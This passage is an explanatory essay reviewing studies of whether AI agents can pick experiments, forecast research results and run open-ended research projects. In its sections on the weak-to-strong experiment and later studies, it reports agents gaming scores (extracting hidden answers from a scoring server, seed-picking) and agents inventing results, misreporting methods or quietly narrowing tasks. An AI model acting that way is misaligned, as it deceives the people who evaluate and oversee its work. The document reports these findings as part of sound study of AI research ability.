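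The tasks are also small. Each needs a single GPU, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. At an AI company, an experiment might tie up thousands of GPUs, and several teams might depend on the result. Jaffe and Sherburn chose quick, reliable scoring because they needed it to compare 20 models fairly. But sceptics who think models are good mainly at work that can be checked would have predicted good results under these conditions.

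Other features of the study may make models look worse than they are. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to tune the software around the models and spent about one-thirtieth as much on an attempt by Opus 5.5 as on an expert's. They also suggest that laboratories may not yet be training models specifically to choose experiments, so the skill could improve faster once laboratories do.

The Coder, like the monitors, is a Claude model. This might give Claude Researchers an advantage, because they may write instructions that suit it. GPT-6 Astra still came close to the best Claude models, so any advantage is probably not large. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because they would need P-Zero's cooperation to rerun the secret tasks with a different Coder.

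Models have done less well when asked to judge ideas without running anything. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer in *TASTE*, a separate benchmark despite the similar name. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement between people. Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) found in *IdeaTaste* that models' proposals matched researchers' later work much better in broad direction than in concrete approach.

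These benchmarks reward agreement with people, so a model could lose marks for a better idea that nobody else had. But the difference from TasteVal may also be real. A Researcher in TasteVal can recover from a poor first idea because it sees the result and tries again twenty times, while someone judging a proposal on paper sees no results.

### Predicting the score of the next experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict the results of experiments. They took 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four of the tasks. For each experiment, they gave the model the task, the proposed experiment, and the earlier experiments in that attempt with their scores, and asked it to predict the validation score.

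They divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that attempt. If the loss in the duplicate-filter project had changed by an average of 0.04 between experiments, and a model predicted 3.26 when the result was 3.24, its scaled error would be 0.02 ÷ 0.04 = 0.5.

Predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. No predictor can be perfect, because the same experiment can produce different results. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that the lowest achievable error is about 0.211. The best models have closed about half the gap between the last-score rule and that limit, with an error of roughly 0.41. Their error has been falling by only about 0.05 a year. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about October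 2030.

This fall in error can't be compared directly with a multiplier that doubles every three months, because the two are measured on different scales, though it looks slower. Choosing an experiment doesn't require an exact forecast. A researcher can see that a filter is worth testing without knowing whether the loss will be 3.24 or 3.26, and uncertainty about the result is often the reason to run the experiment. Better predictions would mainly help researchers skip experiments with obvious outcomes.

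This evidence gives only limited support to LeCun's argument that models need to predict the consequences of their actions. Models are still far from predicting results reliably, as he would expect, but the best of them chose experiments at least as efficiently as experts. They could do so partly because each mistake used only an hour or two of GPU time. When a single experiment takes weeks, a researcher has fewer chances to correct a bad guess, so predicting the result matters much more.

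## Can a model predict results before an experiment is run?

A researcher who can predict a result does not need to run the experiment. Models did not need accurate predictions on TasteVal, because mistakes there wasted little compute. But a laboratory whose experiments each occupy hundreds of GPUs for a week can test only a few of its ideas, so it has to guess which ones to test.

Suppose a team has ten ideas, each costs $10,000 to test, and the budget is $30,000. Two of the ideas would work, but nobody knows which. If the team picks three at random, it has a 53% chance of testing at least one that works. Now suppose someone rules out five ideas in advance. If none of the five would have worked, the team picks three of the remaining five and its chance rises to 90%. If one of the two good ideas was thrown out by mistake, the chance is still 60%. The team does worse than guessing only if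 both good ideas go. (The numbers are invented.)

A forecast can be fairly unreliable and still save money, as long as it beats a simple guess. Showing that it does takes some care, because the model may have read the result during training, or a crude rule may predict the result just as well.

### Which of two published ideas worked better

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two ideas from the same research paper, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and asked which had won on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. It got 77% of 1,585 test pairs right, compared with about 52% before fine-tuning. The model is unlikely to have seen the answers, because every test pair included an idea published after GPT-4.1's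 training data ended, and the search covered only papers from before that date.

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, which is a bit harsh. They asked about each pair of ideas twice, with the order swapped, and gave credit only if the model chose the correct one both times, so flipping a coin each time would score 25%.

Papers usually report that their new method beat older ones, so picking the newer idea is an obvious rule to try. The fine-tuned model does not seem to have relied on this rule, because its accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea had won.

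This is also the only one of the five studies in this section that tested people on the same items as the model. Groups of five experts judged 45 pairs in their own specialism, taking about nine minutes per pair. The majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance, while the model was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, luck could explain a good part of the gap. The best expert on each topic, picked afterwards based on the same pairs, averaged 60%. Judging a summary in nine minutes is also very different from how a researcher decides whether to spend a month on an idea.

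Wen and colleagues then tested the model on 33 unpublished comparisons, each between a new idea and its baseline. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The model was right 63.6% of the time, with a margin of error of about 16 points. This figure is hard to judge because Wen and colleagues do not report how often always picking the baseline would have been right.

### A small model and a simple rule

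A smaller model can also make these predictions. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on most of them. The trained model was right on 77.1% of 869 test pairs, under the same swapped-order rule. GPT-5, without training on the task, scored 61.1%. The researchers did not test people.

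But the newer idea won far more often than the older one in these test pairs. Always choosing the newer idea, and sticking to an arbitrary choice when both came from the same year, would score about 67%, which beats GPT-5 and comes within ten points of the trained model. The trained model had learned more than this rule, since it was right about 70% of the time when the older idea won.

Memorisation is also harder to rule out here, because the training and test ideas come from the same years and the developer of the underlying model, Qwen3, has not published when its training data ended. Mule and colleagues reply that they removed results from the descriptions, and that the model would have had to memorise a very large number of comparisons. They also tested newer ideas from outside language processing. On 705 pairs from 2024 onwards, their best model scored 49% and GPT-5 46%. On the 52 pairs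 from 2025 onwards, the scores were 57.7% and 48.1%, a difference of five pairs. Their model had therefore lost most of its advantage over GPT-5, but either the change of field or the change of date may explain this.

Training a model to write out its reasoning had mixed results. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own reasoning instead of on the outcomes alone, accuracy fell from 77% to 48%, probably because the reasoning was poor. Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train versions that explained their choices. Two of these scored 71% on the main test, compared with 77.1% for the version that only gave an answer. They did slightly better than the answer-only version on newer ideas from other fields, scoring 48% and 49% against its 46%. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, one scored 67.5% and the other 61.8%, compared with 63.4% for the answer-only version. The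 reasoning may not explain these gains. The version that scored 67.5% often gave superficial reasons, such as that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Another version stopped reasoning, because the reward depended only on the answer and its format, and still scored 65.9% on Wen and colleagues' pairs.

### Choosing among candidates an agent has just written

A research agent has to choose among its own untested programs, which is closer to the real planning problem. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) built a predictor into such an agent at Meta. At each step, the agent writes 15 candidate programs. A language model then compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament, using their plans and code and the scores of programs the agent has already run. The agent runs only the winner in full.

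The test covered 20 machine-learning tasks, with ten attempts per task and 24 hours on one GPU per attempt. A score of 0 is the worst result by any agent, and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent chose among its candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model read the plans, code and earlier scores | 0.711 |
| The model also saw the results of five-minute pilot experiments | 0.729 |
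| The agent ran every candidate and kept the best (extra time not counted) | 0.748 |

Both predictors improved the agent's results modestly. A randomly chosen attempt with either predictor had about a 59% chance of beating one without, where 50% would mean no difference, and the intervals only just exclude 50%. The time saving was larger, as the agent with either predictor needed roughly 15 hours to match what the unguided agent achieved in 24.

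The candidates were new programs, so their scores cannot have been in the training data, though the model may well have learned in training which methods suit these public tasks. Foster and colleagues did not test people.

On a separate set of 1,000 pairs from earlier runs, GPT-5 picked the more promising candidate 65% of the time from reading alone, against 50% for guessing. With five-minute pilots it reached 79%, and with four hours of pilots 84%. Most of the benefit came from the first five minutes. (The agents tended to stop early and leave time unused, so the researchers told them they had 45 minutes.)

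Foster and colleagues asked only for a ranking because their early trials showed that models forecast actual scores unreliably. A ranking is enough to choose what to run next, but a laboratory also needs a rough estimate of the gain to decide whether even the best candidate is worth its cost.

### What records of past experiments add

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much a proposed change to a fixed starting recipe would help, with or without records of earlier experiments. They used 2,653 of their own experiments in nine settings, from pre-training small models to making a finished model run faster.

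The rank correlation between the predicted and real rankings is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. Over five settings, it averaged 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. In a separate test, records from other settings raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73, but that test covered only similar kinds of pre-training.

One of the simple methods Claude had to beat takes the most similar past experiments and predicts their median result. That prediction can be badly wrong when the starting recipe differs. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, the optimiser from the NanoGPT speedrun. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so the simple method predicted an improvement. But this recipe already used Muon, and the change made the model worse, by almost exactly the amount Claude predicted even without records.

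Wang and colleagues also ran a fixed-budget test, in which each method picked 3 of 16 candidates. The table shows the average gap between the best of those three and the best of all 16 in four of the settings. A smaller gap is better.

| Setting and unit | Random choice | Most similar past experiments | Claude without records | Claude with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a small model (thousandths of a bit per byte of text) | 13.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
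| Training on mathematics (percentage points) | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Reinforcement learning on code (percentage points) | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Running a finished model faster (tokens per second) | 4.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Claude with records did best in three of these four, and the simple method did best in the last. The differences in the first row call for some caution because, when the researchers repeated the starting recipe with different random seeds, its score varied with a standard deviation of 5.4 thousandths. Records improved Claude's choice by only 2.1 thousandths, so most of the improvement a laboratory would notice came from avoiding bad candidates, which Claude could largely do without records.

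Forecasting costs much less than running experiments. Predictions for 16 candidates cost about $6, while a typical experiment costs about $127. Testing all 16 would cost around $2,030, while forecasting them and testing three would cost about $390. At the same price per GPU-hour, the whole collection of records cost roughly half a million dollars, though a laboratory produces such records anyway as it works.

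More reasoning made surprisingly little difference in the setting where Wang and colleagues varied it. Going from the lowest reasoning level to the highest raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest level raised it to 0.89. The worst of the 13 models they tried there did better with records than the best did without them. Extra reasoning helped a lot on TasteVal, perhaps because the Researcher could use it to plan experiments and then learn from the results.

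Claude is unlikely to have seen the outcomes, because they came from the researchers' own runs, although the starting recipes were mostly adapted from public ones. Again there was no comparison with people, and researchers with the same records might also have improved a great deal.

### Forecasting its own proposals

In all four of these studies, someone else had set the question. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven new papers on language processing and let them choose their own questions. Each model worked on each paper twice, once alone and once as a team of several copies. Each time, it proposed five cheap experiments, set a threshold for each result, estimated the probability of passing it, and ranked the five. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments.

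Kanke scored the forecasts by their average squared error, known as the Brier score. A forecast of 70% for an experiment that passes has a squared error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The models averaged 0.192. Forecasting the pass rate from the other six papers for every experiment would have scored 0.240, so the models showed some predictive skill. But a fresh copy of the same model forecast about as well after seeing only the paper and the five written proposals, so the literature search and the time spent with the code had not measurably improved the forecasts.

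The papers appeared in August and September 2026 and the tests took place in early October, so the results were almost certainly not in the training data. Kanke had no human forecasters, and AI models made all the quality judgements.

Whether a proposal passes also depends on the threshold the model sets. For one paper, four proposals tested nearly the same claim, and the reviewers read all four results as supporting it. The three that required a difference of 5 percentage points passed, while the one that required 8 failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set stricter tests than the Claude models and passed about half as often, so the difference in pass rates is weak evidence of whose ideas were better.

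The rankings were less useful than the forecasts. A model's first choice matched the experiment that three AI auditors valued most in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. Picking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. The auditors had already seen the results and tended to prefer experiments that passed, so the 38% may partly reflect a preference for safe experiments shared by the model and the auditors.

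### Why picking is easier than proposing

Picking the better of two ideas is easier than proposing a good one, because the good idea is already supplied and a random guess is right half the time. Proposing one requires searching a vast number of possibilities, most of which are useless.

Picking the better idea is also easier with the published pairs than with a real shortlist. Somebody had thought each published idea worth building and writing up, and the researchers left out ties and near-ties. A real shortlist has many close calls and includes ideas that nobody has managed to get working.

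A model that always picked the best candidate would also be limited by the candidates available. Foster and colleagues' agent scored 0.748 when it ran every candidate and kept the best at each step. Reaching the best published results would mostly require better candidates, which better selection cannot provide.

A laboratory could generate many proposals and use a predictor to choose among them. Suppose one proposal in 128 is excellent. In a knockout tournament it has to win seven comparisons, and if the predictor gets each one right 77% of the time, the excellent proposal wins with probability 0.77⁷, or about 16%. That is far better than the 0.8% chance of drawing it at random, but the laboratory would still usually miss it. An excellent idea should be easier to recognise than an average one, so the real odds may be better, but the predictor can only choose it if someone has proposed it.

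Kanke's results suggest that this is a real limit. The judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a way that most researchers would not have thought of. In another check, 44% of the proposals matched a follow-up experiment that models had listed after reading only the paper. For one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same experiment first, whether working alone or in teams. Generating more proposals helps much less if the same ones keep recurring.

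### What the studies agree on

Models can rank untested ideas better than chance, and in most of these tests better than a simple rule, but none of the studies shows that they can predict results reliably enough to replace experiments. The findings therefore do little to support or weaken LeCun's argument about world models. A laboratory would benefit most from such forecasts by using them to drop the weakest candidates and then running short pilots on the rest.

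Across the studies, seeing results also generally helped more than thinking longer. Training on past outcomes helped in the first two, pilot experiments helped in the third, and records helped in the fourth. The agents in *rTaste* read a good deal, but this did not improve their forecasts. Similarly, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 42% to 53% when Wen and colleagues gave it summaries of whole papers, but fell to 39% when they gave it abstracts, which leave out most of the results. If this holds at larger scale, the companies with the most complete records of their own failed experiments will have the best predictors, and outsiders will find it hard to check how accurate those predictors are.

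The only evidence on whether models predict results better than people do is the test on 45 pairs, in which the experts had no experimental records and no chance to run a pilot.

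## Can a model choose the problem and run an open-ended project?

In nearly all the tests so far, someone other than the model chose the problem and how to score it. Fewer studies have had a model run a whole project, and two of the main ones seem to conflict. In one, AI agents recovered four times as much of a performance gap as two researchers had. In the other, agents wrote two research papers, and expert reviewers rejected both.

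The best-known early attempt was the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. It came up with ideas for machine-learning papers, ran experiments starting from code templates and wrote up the results. An independent evaluation found that it reviewed the literature poorly and that its experiments often failed. A second version worked without templates, and in 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Fujimura (2026) points out in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* that people still chose the research area and picked which papers to submit.

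One acceptance is weak evidence of research ability. A developer can cheaply generate many papers, submit them and report only the successes, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Peer review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and rerunning the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

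### A research problem with a score

In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave agents a problem with a numerical score, so the results could be judged without peer review. The problem, described by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, was how to train a capable model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are.

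The weak teacher was a model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. On the main task, the teacher judged which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and it was often wrong. The student had to learn from these unreliable judgements. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after training on correct answers − teacher's accuracy)

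Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time. A method that brings the student to 64.6% recovers 0.23 of the gap, and one that brings it to 79.4% recovers 0.97. (The accuracies are invented.)

Anthropic reported those two scores. Two of its researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings and code with each other. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

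The agents put in far more hours than the people, but the cost was similar. Two people working seven eight-hour days would put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that METR used in its NanoGPT study. That is roughly what the agents cost, before counting the computing the people used. The people were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to devise their own. The result shows that agents can be good value on this kind of problem, but not that they have better ideas than researchers with the same freedom.

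Most of the agents' ideas were simple. One method recovered 0.68 by training the student first on the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all the examples at a lower learning rate. Another recovered 0.75 by keeping only the half of the examples where the teacher's labels best fit patterns the student had already learned.

Before the agents started, people chose the problem, the two models, the datasets and the score, and built working versions of the older methods. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar approaches, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers. But agents did worse when they had to follow a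 fixed sequence of steps set by people, because they could no longer try a quick test before committing to a full experiment.

Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible here, since each training run took less than two hours and the score showed which ideas had worked. Trying many ideas would help less when experiments are slow or results are hard to judge.

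### Cheating the score, and using the ideas elsewhere

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a version of the task that involved checking math answers, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and told the student to pick it and ignore the teacher. On a coding version, where the student was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, an agent ran the programs and read off the result.

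Agents could extract the hidden answers from the scoring server by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score went up. Some also trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions prevented the tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated.

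Even honest agents could check their methods against the test data as often as they liked, so 0.97 may be slightly too high. The methods' results on tasks that the agents had not used to develop them are a better guide. With some retuning of its settings, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding result was about twice the best human-tuned one. The second method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

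Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models. Accuracy rose by 0.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical write-up it had recovered 0.78, so Anthropic may not have tested the best method at this scale. The researchers blame their simple way of measuring the model's preferences and do not think the failure is fundamental. They also say that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work on, which is a drawback for anyone hoping to use them to build a better successor.

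Anthropic called this an "open-ended research project" in its June essay, though it noted that people chose the problem and the scoring. In its April summary, it had described the problem as "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success. The April description is more accurate, because the agents chose their own methods and experiments but never had to decide what would count as an answer.

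### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do open-ended research, in the study behind Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that they cannot yet. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, asked an agent to answer each one, and had researchers who wrote the papers review the results. They call this a "shadow evaluation". The agent could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

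One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its earlier examples. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, and rented GPUs. Each could also send drafts to several AI reviewers.

The reviewers gave these scores, with higher numbers being better:

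| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although people had to fix one bug in the software around the model. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

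The agents also started with sensible ideas, which the reviewers found similar to their own early approaches. Their problems began when the first experiments gave disappointing results. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, after small tests on data it had mostly altered artificially. It then spent the rest of the project on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

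Small tests are risky here because they can miss real effects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two of the six approaches would have worked and each test has a 40% chance of revealing a real effect. The agent would miss both 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and could easily conclude that nothing works. A careful researcher would ask whether the test could have detected an effect before giving up on the idea.

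The personas agent also committed too early. It had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods, but settled on the first after five hours because the early results looked good. Both agents made small corrections later, such as rerunning an experiment or adding a check, but neither started again with a different approach.

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, and it raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. But it listed these objections among many minor complaints, and the agents tended to fix the minor ones and add caveats for the rest. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

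Each agent finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent, although it could check the balance at any time. At the original deadline, both had submitted papers that their own reviewer still rated below the standard for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues gave them another 24 hours, but this did not change the outcome. The researchers suspect that agents misjudge what they can do in a given time because they learned from text about people, who work much more slowly.

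Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped their more attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught five cases in which its helpers had invented or misreported results. The agents had no numerical score to exploit, and the main agent had instructions to check its helpers' work, so these findings don't show that Opus 4.8 is more honest than Opus 4.6.

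Reasoning improved the papers but didn't fix the main problems, which were mistakes in directing the research. In pilot runs with reasoning switched off, the literature reviews and writing were much worse, but the agents made the same kinds of mistakes.

### How much two cases can show

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the model or the software around it was to blame. This agent did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing. They judged that it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

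Two questions is a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. They may also have preferred the approaches they had taken themselves. The core research team lists its scepticism about self-improving AI as another possible bias. These problems would matter more if the papers had been borderline, but their overall scores were 1 and 2 out of 6, and the AI reviewers mostly agreed. I think a blind reviewer would also have rejected them, though possibly less harshly.

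A bigger gap is that no person attempted either question under the same conditions. The original researchers took months and used far more computing, and a good researcher given six days might also have failed to write a publishable paper. The study shows that the agents fell well short of a top conference's standard, but not how they compare with people given the same time and computing.

The task also required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had failed, which may have pushed the tables agent towards its negative conclusion. A laboratory that uses agents could easily remove that pressure.

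### What newer models have done since

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, but do not appear to have published results as of late November 2026. The repeat matters because *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that a test run once shows only how the models of that time performed, and that tests rerun on later models have usually shown large gains. That argument is fair, but some of its examples are tests of well-specified tasks, where sceptics already expect fast progress.

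The closest test of newer models comes from the natural sciences. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents, including ones running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each attempted all 15. The agents were given the conditions and had no time limit.

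None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Most often, these papers reported work the agent had not done, described a method that did not match the code, or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records. Eleven of Astra's 15 papers passed the integrity check, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Opus 5.5's. No paper from the other six agents passed it.

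The marking was so strict that a single unmet condition failed a paper, and some papers by people might fail too. Astra also did the marking, which could have helped its own papers. Even so, the logs contained some of the problems that Kirgis and colleagues had found. Agents checked their own work too leniently and seldom went back to try another approach, and some quietly reduced the scope of the task. Newer models may therefore have become more reliable at reporting what they did without yet being good at running a project.

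### Why the results differ

Test conditions probably explain the difference between the weak-to-strong result and the rejected papers. Better models do not explain it, because the successful agents used the older model. Opus 4.8 wrote both rejected papers but also came close to the human experts on TasteVal.

| Study | Who chose the question | What counted as success | Feedback during the work | Outcome |
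|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong experiment | People | One score, fixed in advance | A score for each submission | 0.97 of the gap recovered |
| Shadow evaluations | People | The judgement of expert reviewers | AI reviews of drafts | Both papers rejected |
| *Into the Unknown* | People | A list of conditions, known in advance | The agent's own checks | None of 135 papers met every condition |

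People chose the question in all three studies, so who chose it cannot alone explain the results. But in the weak-to-strong experiment, people also turned the question into a test by picking suitable models, building datasets that were hard to game and defining what counted as improvement. An agent with a bad idea got a low score and could move on. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to build the test themselves, and the reviewers' most serious complaints were about problems with those tests, such as data that was hand-picked or too limited to support the conclusions.

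The type of feedback matters too. An agent whose score rises from 0.40 to 0.55 can see that its last change helped, but after a rejection from a reviewer it has to work out which criticism is fatal and whether to repair the project or abandon it. *Into the Unknown* suggests that knowing the criteria is also not enough if the agent has to judge for itself whether it has met them.

The standards also differed. The weak-to-strong agents had to beat four existing methods, while the others had to write papers that would satisfy specialists. Nobody asked reviewers whether the weak-to-strong methods were good enough for NeurIPS, and reviewers might well have marked them down for failing to improve Sonnet 4.

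Left alone, the weak-to-strong agents crowded into a few approaches, much as the shadow-evaluation agents settled too early on one. Anthropic's researchers corrected this in the weak-to-strong agents by assigning each a different direction, which took very little of the researchers' time. For now, it may be most productive for people to choose the problem, build the test and spread agents across several approaches, then let the agents do the rest. This is still human-directed research at the broadest level, though agents make many of the narrower decisions. Anthropic's researchers expect the main bottleneck in this kind of research to shift from proposing ideas to designing good evaluations.

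### When the model chooses the problem

Fujimura let agents choose the question as well. A person set a broad area in a sentence or two. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol then wrote candidate questions, chose one, ran the study on a laptop and wrote a paper. Another model criticised the agent's best candidate questions, and a third reviewed the draft. All five runs produced a finished paper without research advice from people, and Fujimura reported all of them, not just the best.

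Outside AI reviewers rated the five papers at or near the standard of a workshop, which is usually lower than that of a main conference. No human experts assessed the papers. The ratings are only weak evidence of quality, because one of the AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations had recommended accepting drafts of papers that experts later rejected.

The earlier trial runs may be more revealing, because the agents' topics changed greatly with small changes to the instructions. In the first run, which set no area, the agent listed two ideas, chose a classical probability problem and finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours. When the instructions set the field as computer science, seven of the 15 candidate ideas in one run were about compression, storage and similar topics. The agent seemed to be getting its ideas from the limits of its laptop. After Fujimura removed the field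 and suggested social problems that could be studied with open data, 14 of 15 candidates were about such problems, and the agent chose to study pollutants in drinking water.

Fujimura also changed other instructions and sometimes the model, so these comparisons were not controlled. Human researchers usually have some settled view of what is important, even though their interests also depend on what their employers ask for, and there is little sign of such a view here. If a sentence can change an agent's research agenda this much, the person who writes it still directs a good part of the research.

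*IdeaTaste* tests the choice of ideas on a much larger scale. The researchers gave six models access to papers published through 2025 in four areas, including code generation and machine-learning systems. The models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with the papers people published between January and August 2026.

They summarised each paper and proposal under five headings: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. The main score is the share of the human papers' headings that at least one AI proposal matched, with rarer matches counting for more. Human papers scored only about 11% to 14% against each other, depending on the area. The AI proposals averaged 18% of that human level, though they did somewhat better on the literature they cited, at 26%. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals helped only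 a little.

Human and AI proposals differed most in how they tackled a problem. In one comparison, two human papers proposed changing part of a neural network, while AI proposals for the same problems left the network unchanged and added software around it. This suggests that choosing which problem to work on is less likely to be the main obstacle than sceptics tend to assume. But choosing a popular problem is easier than choosing an important one, and the score measures only whether people were working on the problem.

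None of the six models was among the strongest available, so the leading models might do better. The six included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, both small models. The people writing in 2026 could also react to discoveries made that year, which the agents could not look up.

### Is agreement with people the right standard?

*IdeaTaste* tested whether the unmatched proposals were bad ideas or good ones that everyone had missed. Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half AI proposals and half human papers, without being told which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 39 overall and the human papers 49. The gap was wider for expected success, at 50 against 71.

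AI proposals that matched no human paper scored 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for those that matched one. This suggests the unmatched proposals were usually weaker ideas rather than good ones that people had overlooked. The comparison between human and AI ideas favours people a little, because somebody had already thought each human idea worth carrying out and publishing. Reviewers also correctly guessed that 86% of the AI proposals came from AI, so they may not have been fully blind in practice.

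But agreement did not reliably show which model had better ideas. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and was rated 46.9, close to the human papers' rating. Training a model to maximise agreement could therefore make its proposals worse.

The TASTE benchmark has a related problem, because researchers often disagree about which proposals are good. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their scores in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the strongly confident judgements.

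The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, limited to those where one researcher confidently preferred one proposal by a clear margin. Human experts would score an estimated 77% on these relatively clear cases, and lower on ordinary pairs. Fable 5 still fell short of the experts, though more reasoning raised its score from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest. Every other model was close to chance. Some errors came from models giving too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, although their instructions told them not to.

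Even when experts agree, they may be wrong about which idea will work. Fujimura describes two earlier studies in which experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people, but the advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas. Citations are another possible standard, and *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict how quickly papers would collect them. Models did badly, but the paper cautions that citations may be a flawed measure of a project's quality, since they also depend on factors such as fashion and an author's reputation.

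Agreement with experts is still useful if a laboratory wants a model to screen proposals for a research lead, since the model should share that person's preferences. It is much less useful for deciding whether an AI system could direct research better than people, because a system with better judgement would sometimes disagree with them. Testing that would mean running some projects chosen by people and others chosen by AI systems, with the same budget and the same agents doing the work, and having experts judge the results without knowing who chose each project. TasteVal did something like this for individual experiments. For whole research problems it could take months, and the judges would still have to agree on which results were worth having.

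## Would AI-directed research speed itself up?

If AI systems learned to direct research as well as people do, the first effect would be faster research, because work would no longer have to wait for a person to read the results and decide what to do next. The time saved would depend on how much work people had been doing and on whether the laboratory had enough compute for the extra experiments. It is harder to tell whether research would then keep getting faster, with each model shortening the wait for the next.

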